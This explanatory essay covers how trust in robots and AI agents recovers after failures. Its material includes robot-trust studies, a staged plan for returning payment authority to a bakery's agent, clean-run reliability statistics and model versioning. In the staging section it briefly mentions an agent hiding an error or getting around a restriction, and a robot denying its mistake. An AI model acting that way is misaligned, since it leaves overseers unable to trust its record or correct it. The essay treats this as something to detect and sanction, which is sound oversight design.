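Denying a broken promise can provoke people further. In *I don't believe you* (2019), 82 people played a competitive game with a robot that broke a promise. They were significantly more likely to retaliate if the robot treated the broken promise as a matter of integrity and denied wrongdoing.

The pattern of failures also affects trust. In a study by Tabatabaei and colleagues, a robot failed three times with each person, and trust fell less when it repeated the same mistake than when it made three different ones. People can plan around a familiar fault, but a smaller loss of trust is not evidence that anyone has fixed it.

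In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) asked 30 students whether they would give a robot more work after it failed. The four-legged robot fetched foam bricks in one task and counted them in another. In each task it succeeded, then failed, then showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. The table gives average trust out of 100.

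| Task | After success | After failure | After apology | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching bricks | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 44% |
| Counting bricks | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 38% |

After one failure, 90% of participants said they would give the robot another chance at a similar task, and 63% said so after two. The apology did much more to restore people's sense that the robot was friendly and communicative than their belief in its competence. The five participants with the most negative attitudes to robots trusted it even less after the first apology, and several of them said they would have preferred immediate action. These are students' answers to a question, so they don't show when a building firm would withdraw a robot.

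### A model of how trust changes

Mangalindan and colleagues also used their hospital experiment to build a model of trust with two hidden states, high and low. How likely a person is to move between them depends on whether they sent the robot alone, whether it succeeded and what it said if it failed. The model then uses the trust state and the difficulty of the next delivery to predict how likely the person is to send the robot alone.

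These estimates come from 60 deliveries by each of 16 people. People sent the robot alone on almost every easy delivery and 91% of hard ones when their trust was high, and about half the time when it was low. The next table shows how each event affected trust.

| What just happened | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| The robot succeeded | 100% | 21% |
| It failed and briefly named a cause | 83% | 0% |
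| It failed and explained the cause and the remedy | 74% | 10% |
| It failed, apologised and promised to improve | 67% | 4% |
| It failed and denied making a mistake | 88% | 0% |
| The person steered it | 14% | 0% |

In these figures, a long explanation works best when trust is low and a denial works best when trust is high. Mangalindan and colleagues reject denial if the robot was at fault, so the short explanation is the best remaining way to keep trust high. But a successful delivery was about twice as likely as the best message to regain the trust of someone whose trust was low.

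People also rated their trust from 1 to 10 after every delivery. Mangalindan and colleagues fitted a curve to these ratings, which puts the chance of high trust at 8% for a rating of 2, 50% for 5 and 89% for 8. The model therefore seems to track something people would recognise as trust. It still needs testing on new people, because the ratings came from the same small group as the estimates.

The experiment also shows how trust repair can go wrong. The message that best rebuilt trust was a long explanation that said a smudge on the cameras had caused the mistake and a staff member had cleaned the lens, "so this won't happen again". The robot's success rate nevertheless remained at 75%.

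Avoiding a robot can also prolong distrust of it. People with low trust steer the robot themselves half the time, and those deliveries don't change their trust. By the model's figures, someone with low trust would need about 11 easy deliveries on average to return to high trust in this robot, if it gave a long explanation after each failure, and would still need about 9 with a robot that never failed. Distrustful people need an easier way to see what the robot can do.

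### Returning authority in stages

An operator can let an agent build a new record without risking another large loss. The table shows how this could work for the bakery's agent, which paid a flour mill's invoice twice.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Condition for moving up | What moves it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Read invoices and list the payments it would make | Someone has found and fixed the cause, and the agent catches the duplicate when staff replay the accident | Reading files outside the job suspends it |
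| Reversible actions | Schedule payments that the owner can cancel until evening | The owner has tested cancelling one, and the record supports a failure rate below 5% | A missed duplicate returns it to read-only |
| Confirmed actions | Make final payments after the owner approves each one | The record supports a failure rate below 1% before the owner's corrections | A missed duplicate returns it to read-only; two other errors return it to reversible actions |
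| Unsupervised actions | Pay known suppliers up to $500 without asking | None: larger payments and new suppliers still need approval | Any wrong payment, or a change to the system, returns it to confirmed actions |

An agent that hides an error or gets around a restriction at any stage should go back to read-only access, even if no money is lost, because people can't rely on the record if the agent can leave things out of it.

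Naderi and colleagues propose a similar threshold. After two failures, for example, a robot could start showing its work, ask for confirmation or hand the task to a safer system. Allowing two failures is sensible for small, unrelated errors but too generous for the original fault, because a single repeat shows that the repair didn't work.

The second stage depends on errors being easy to undo. In Naderi and colleagues' study, 77% of participants would rather have used the robot for fetching than for counting, and one reason they gave was that it could correct a wrong item on its next trip. Others said that a wrong delivery could be dangerous if nobody noticed, so an action is reversible only if someone will notice the error in time.

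Requiring confirmation can fail because an owner who has approved 200 correct payments may approve the next without reading it. She or the operator could occasionally submit a fake duplicate invoice to test both the agent and the person checking it. The agent should have no say in whether it gets more autonomy, and the operator shouldn't decide alone, since it may profit from granting that autonomy early.

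### What 299 clean runs can show

Suppose an agent fails in 1% of jobs. The chance that it completes *n* jobs without a failure is 0.99 raised to the power *n*. This falls below 5% when *n* reaches 299:

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495.

An agent with a failure rate of 1% or more would produce 299 clean runs in a row less than 5% of the time. Statisticians say that such a record supports a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the agent's failure rate is below 1%, which would also depend on how likely such a low rate was before the runs.

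| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The highest acceptable failure rate should depend on how bad a failure would be. Under the hospital experiment's scoring, sending the robot alone is worthwhile if it fails less than 13.3% of the time, and 21 deliveries in a row without a failure would support a rate that low. A robot that fails 25% of the time, as this one did, would have only about a 0.2% chance of achieving that record, so a person who waited for it would almost never have handed deliveries back to the robot.

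If one failure occurs, the operator needs 473 runs in total to support the same 1% limit. It can't restart the count, because even an agent with a constant 1% failure rate will eventually produce 299 clean runs in a row, after about 1,900 runs on average. A new count is legitimate only after a real repair, and the operator should set the number of runs in advance.

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, sets out what such a calculation assumes.

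- The test jobs resemble the future ones. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user whose work is nine-tenths the first kind would see about 87% correct answers, and one with the opposite mix about 59%.
- The runs are independent. Ten invoices from one supplier may all succeed for the same reason. If the 299 runs come in batches of ten, and results within a batch have a correlation of 0.5, a standard correction makes them worth only about 54 independent runs. That supports a failure rate below roughly 5.4%, not 1%.
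- Someone judges the results correctly. If the checker misses half of all failures, 299 apparently clean runs support a rate below only 2%.
- The system stays the same throughout.

Ordinary jobs may also never test the fault that caused the accident. If one invoice in 200 is a duplicate, there is a 22% chance that 299 invoices contain none. Zhao distinguishes testing to find faults from testing to estimate how often a system will fail in normal use. The bakery needs both, so staff should replay many duplicate invoices as well as count ordinary payments.

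A long list of corrected bugs does not by itself show that a system has become much more reliable. Zhao describes a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of those faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many.

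The clean-run count should also reflect the severity of failures. Zhao gives the example of a customer-support system that an operator accepts only if the record supports a rate of serious failures below an illustrative 2.5%. That would take 119 conversations without a serious failure, such as disclosing a customer's private details. An awkward phrase wouldn't count as one. Someone who uses an agent twice a week would need more than a year to collect that many conversations, and nearly three years to reach 299. Small users will have to rely on the records of other people who use the agent for similar work.

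### When the model changes

A clean record is evidence about the system that produced it. For a language-model service, Zhao counts the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its instructions, retrieved documents, filters and the routing of requests as part of that system. Changing any of them can make the old record less relevant. The repair is also a change to the system, so years of good conduct before an accident are weaker evidence about the repaired agent than they seem.

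Older branches of engineering have the same difficulty. In *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, Schäbe and Braband (2015) discuss when a product's history can justify using it somewhere new. They quote a recommendation to require a million hours of operation, at least two years of experience and detailed records of even minor changes for the two most demanding safety levels, but few AI agents keep the same model for two years.

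Starting from zero after every update would waste good evidence, though. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) recommends estimating how much the change has altered the old reliability. With software, an operator can measure part of this by giving the new version 299 past jobs, without letting it act, and comparing its decisions with the old version's. If all of them match, the two versions probably disagree on fewer than 1% of similar jobs. The new version can fail only where the old one failed or where the two differ. So if the old record supported a failure rate below 1%, the operator can be at least 90% confident that both bounds hold and the new rate is below 2%. The agent could then return to unsupervised work on small payments while it builds a record of its own.

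An agent's bad record should carry over to a new version more readily than its good record. Otherwise an operator could erase an accident by changing a line of the agent's instructions and calling the result a new version. The accident should stay on the record until the new version passes a test that recreates it. Operators also need to know when an agent has changed, so the log should give the version used for every job, and developers should announce updates.

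### Copies of one model

When one copy of an agent fails, the operator has to decide which others to restrict. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) considers a similar question for the law. In its example, Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna gets the blame for whatever either of them does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law has to tell them apart. If each twin is happy as long as either gets what she wants, the law has to punish both. The paper concludes that the law should group AIs by their goals.

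That makes sense for deterrence, but reliability depends on shared causes of error. Two copies of an agent that work for rival companies may have opposite goals and still misread the same invoice.

| Where the fault lies | Whose authority to reduce |
|---|---|
| The model's weights | Every copy of that version that does similar work |
| An operator's instructions or permissions | All agents that share them, whichever model they run |
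| Notes that one agent saved | That agent and any others that read the notes |

Until someone finds the cause, the operator should assume that every copy doing the same job has the fault, but it can limit any restriction to that job. For example, if one copy pays a bill twice, a copy that only drafts emails can keep working.

Identical copies of an agent can also pool their clean runs into one record. Fifty copies could collect 299 clean runs in an afternoon, but they would all miss the same unusual case, so 299 runs on similar invoices are weaker evidence of reliability than 299 runs on varied ones.

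Someone must also keep the record after copies of an agent disappear. Arbel and colleagues give an example of an accident in which some of the agents involved no longer exist by the time investigators arrive. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company that people would own and AIs would run, with a digital certificate on every action. The basic idea also applies without such a company. If the record belongs to the operator as well as to the individual agent, the operator can't clear it by deleting one copy and starting another.

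### When someone else made the mistake

An agent also has to decide when to rely again on a person who gave it bad information. It can't test that person hundreds of times, and a user would rightly resent having to complete a trial period for their own software. The agent can compare the effort of a check with the loss it might prevent. If checking a file takes one minute and using the wrong one wastes two hours, the check is worthwhile whenever the chance of a wrong file is above 1 in 120. The agent may as well check every file and say nothing unless it finds a problem. It should ask the user to confirm only when a mistake would be hard to undo, and it should never reduce the user's authority over it.

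An agent's failure may also change how the person behaves. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* argues that people who lose trust in an automated partner may cooperate less and so become less reliable partners, though it cites one study that suggests otherwise. If a user starts skipping the agent's questions after an accident, the agent should check its own record before treating the user as careless.

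Another company's agent can go through the same stages as the bakery's. After a supplier's agent ships the wrong parts, the buyer's agent could place small orders, inspect each delivery before paying, and raise the order limit as correct deliveries accumulate. It should also ask the supplier which version of the agent made the mistake and what has changed since. If the supplier won't answer, the buyer can judge the agent only by its deliveries and should keep orders small for longer.
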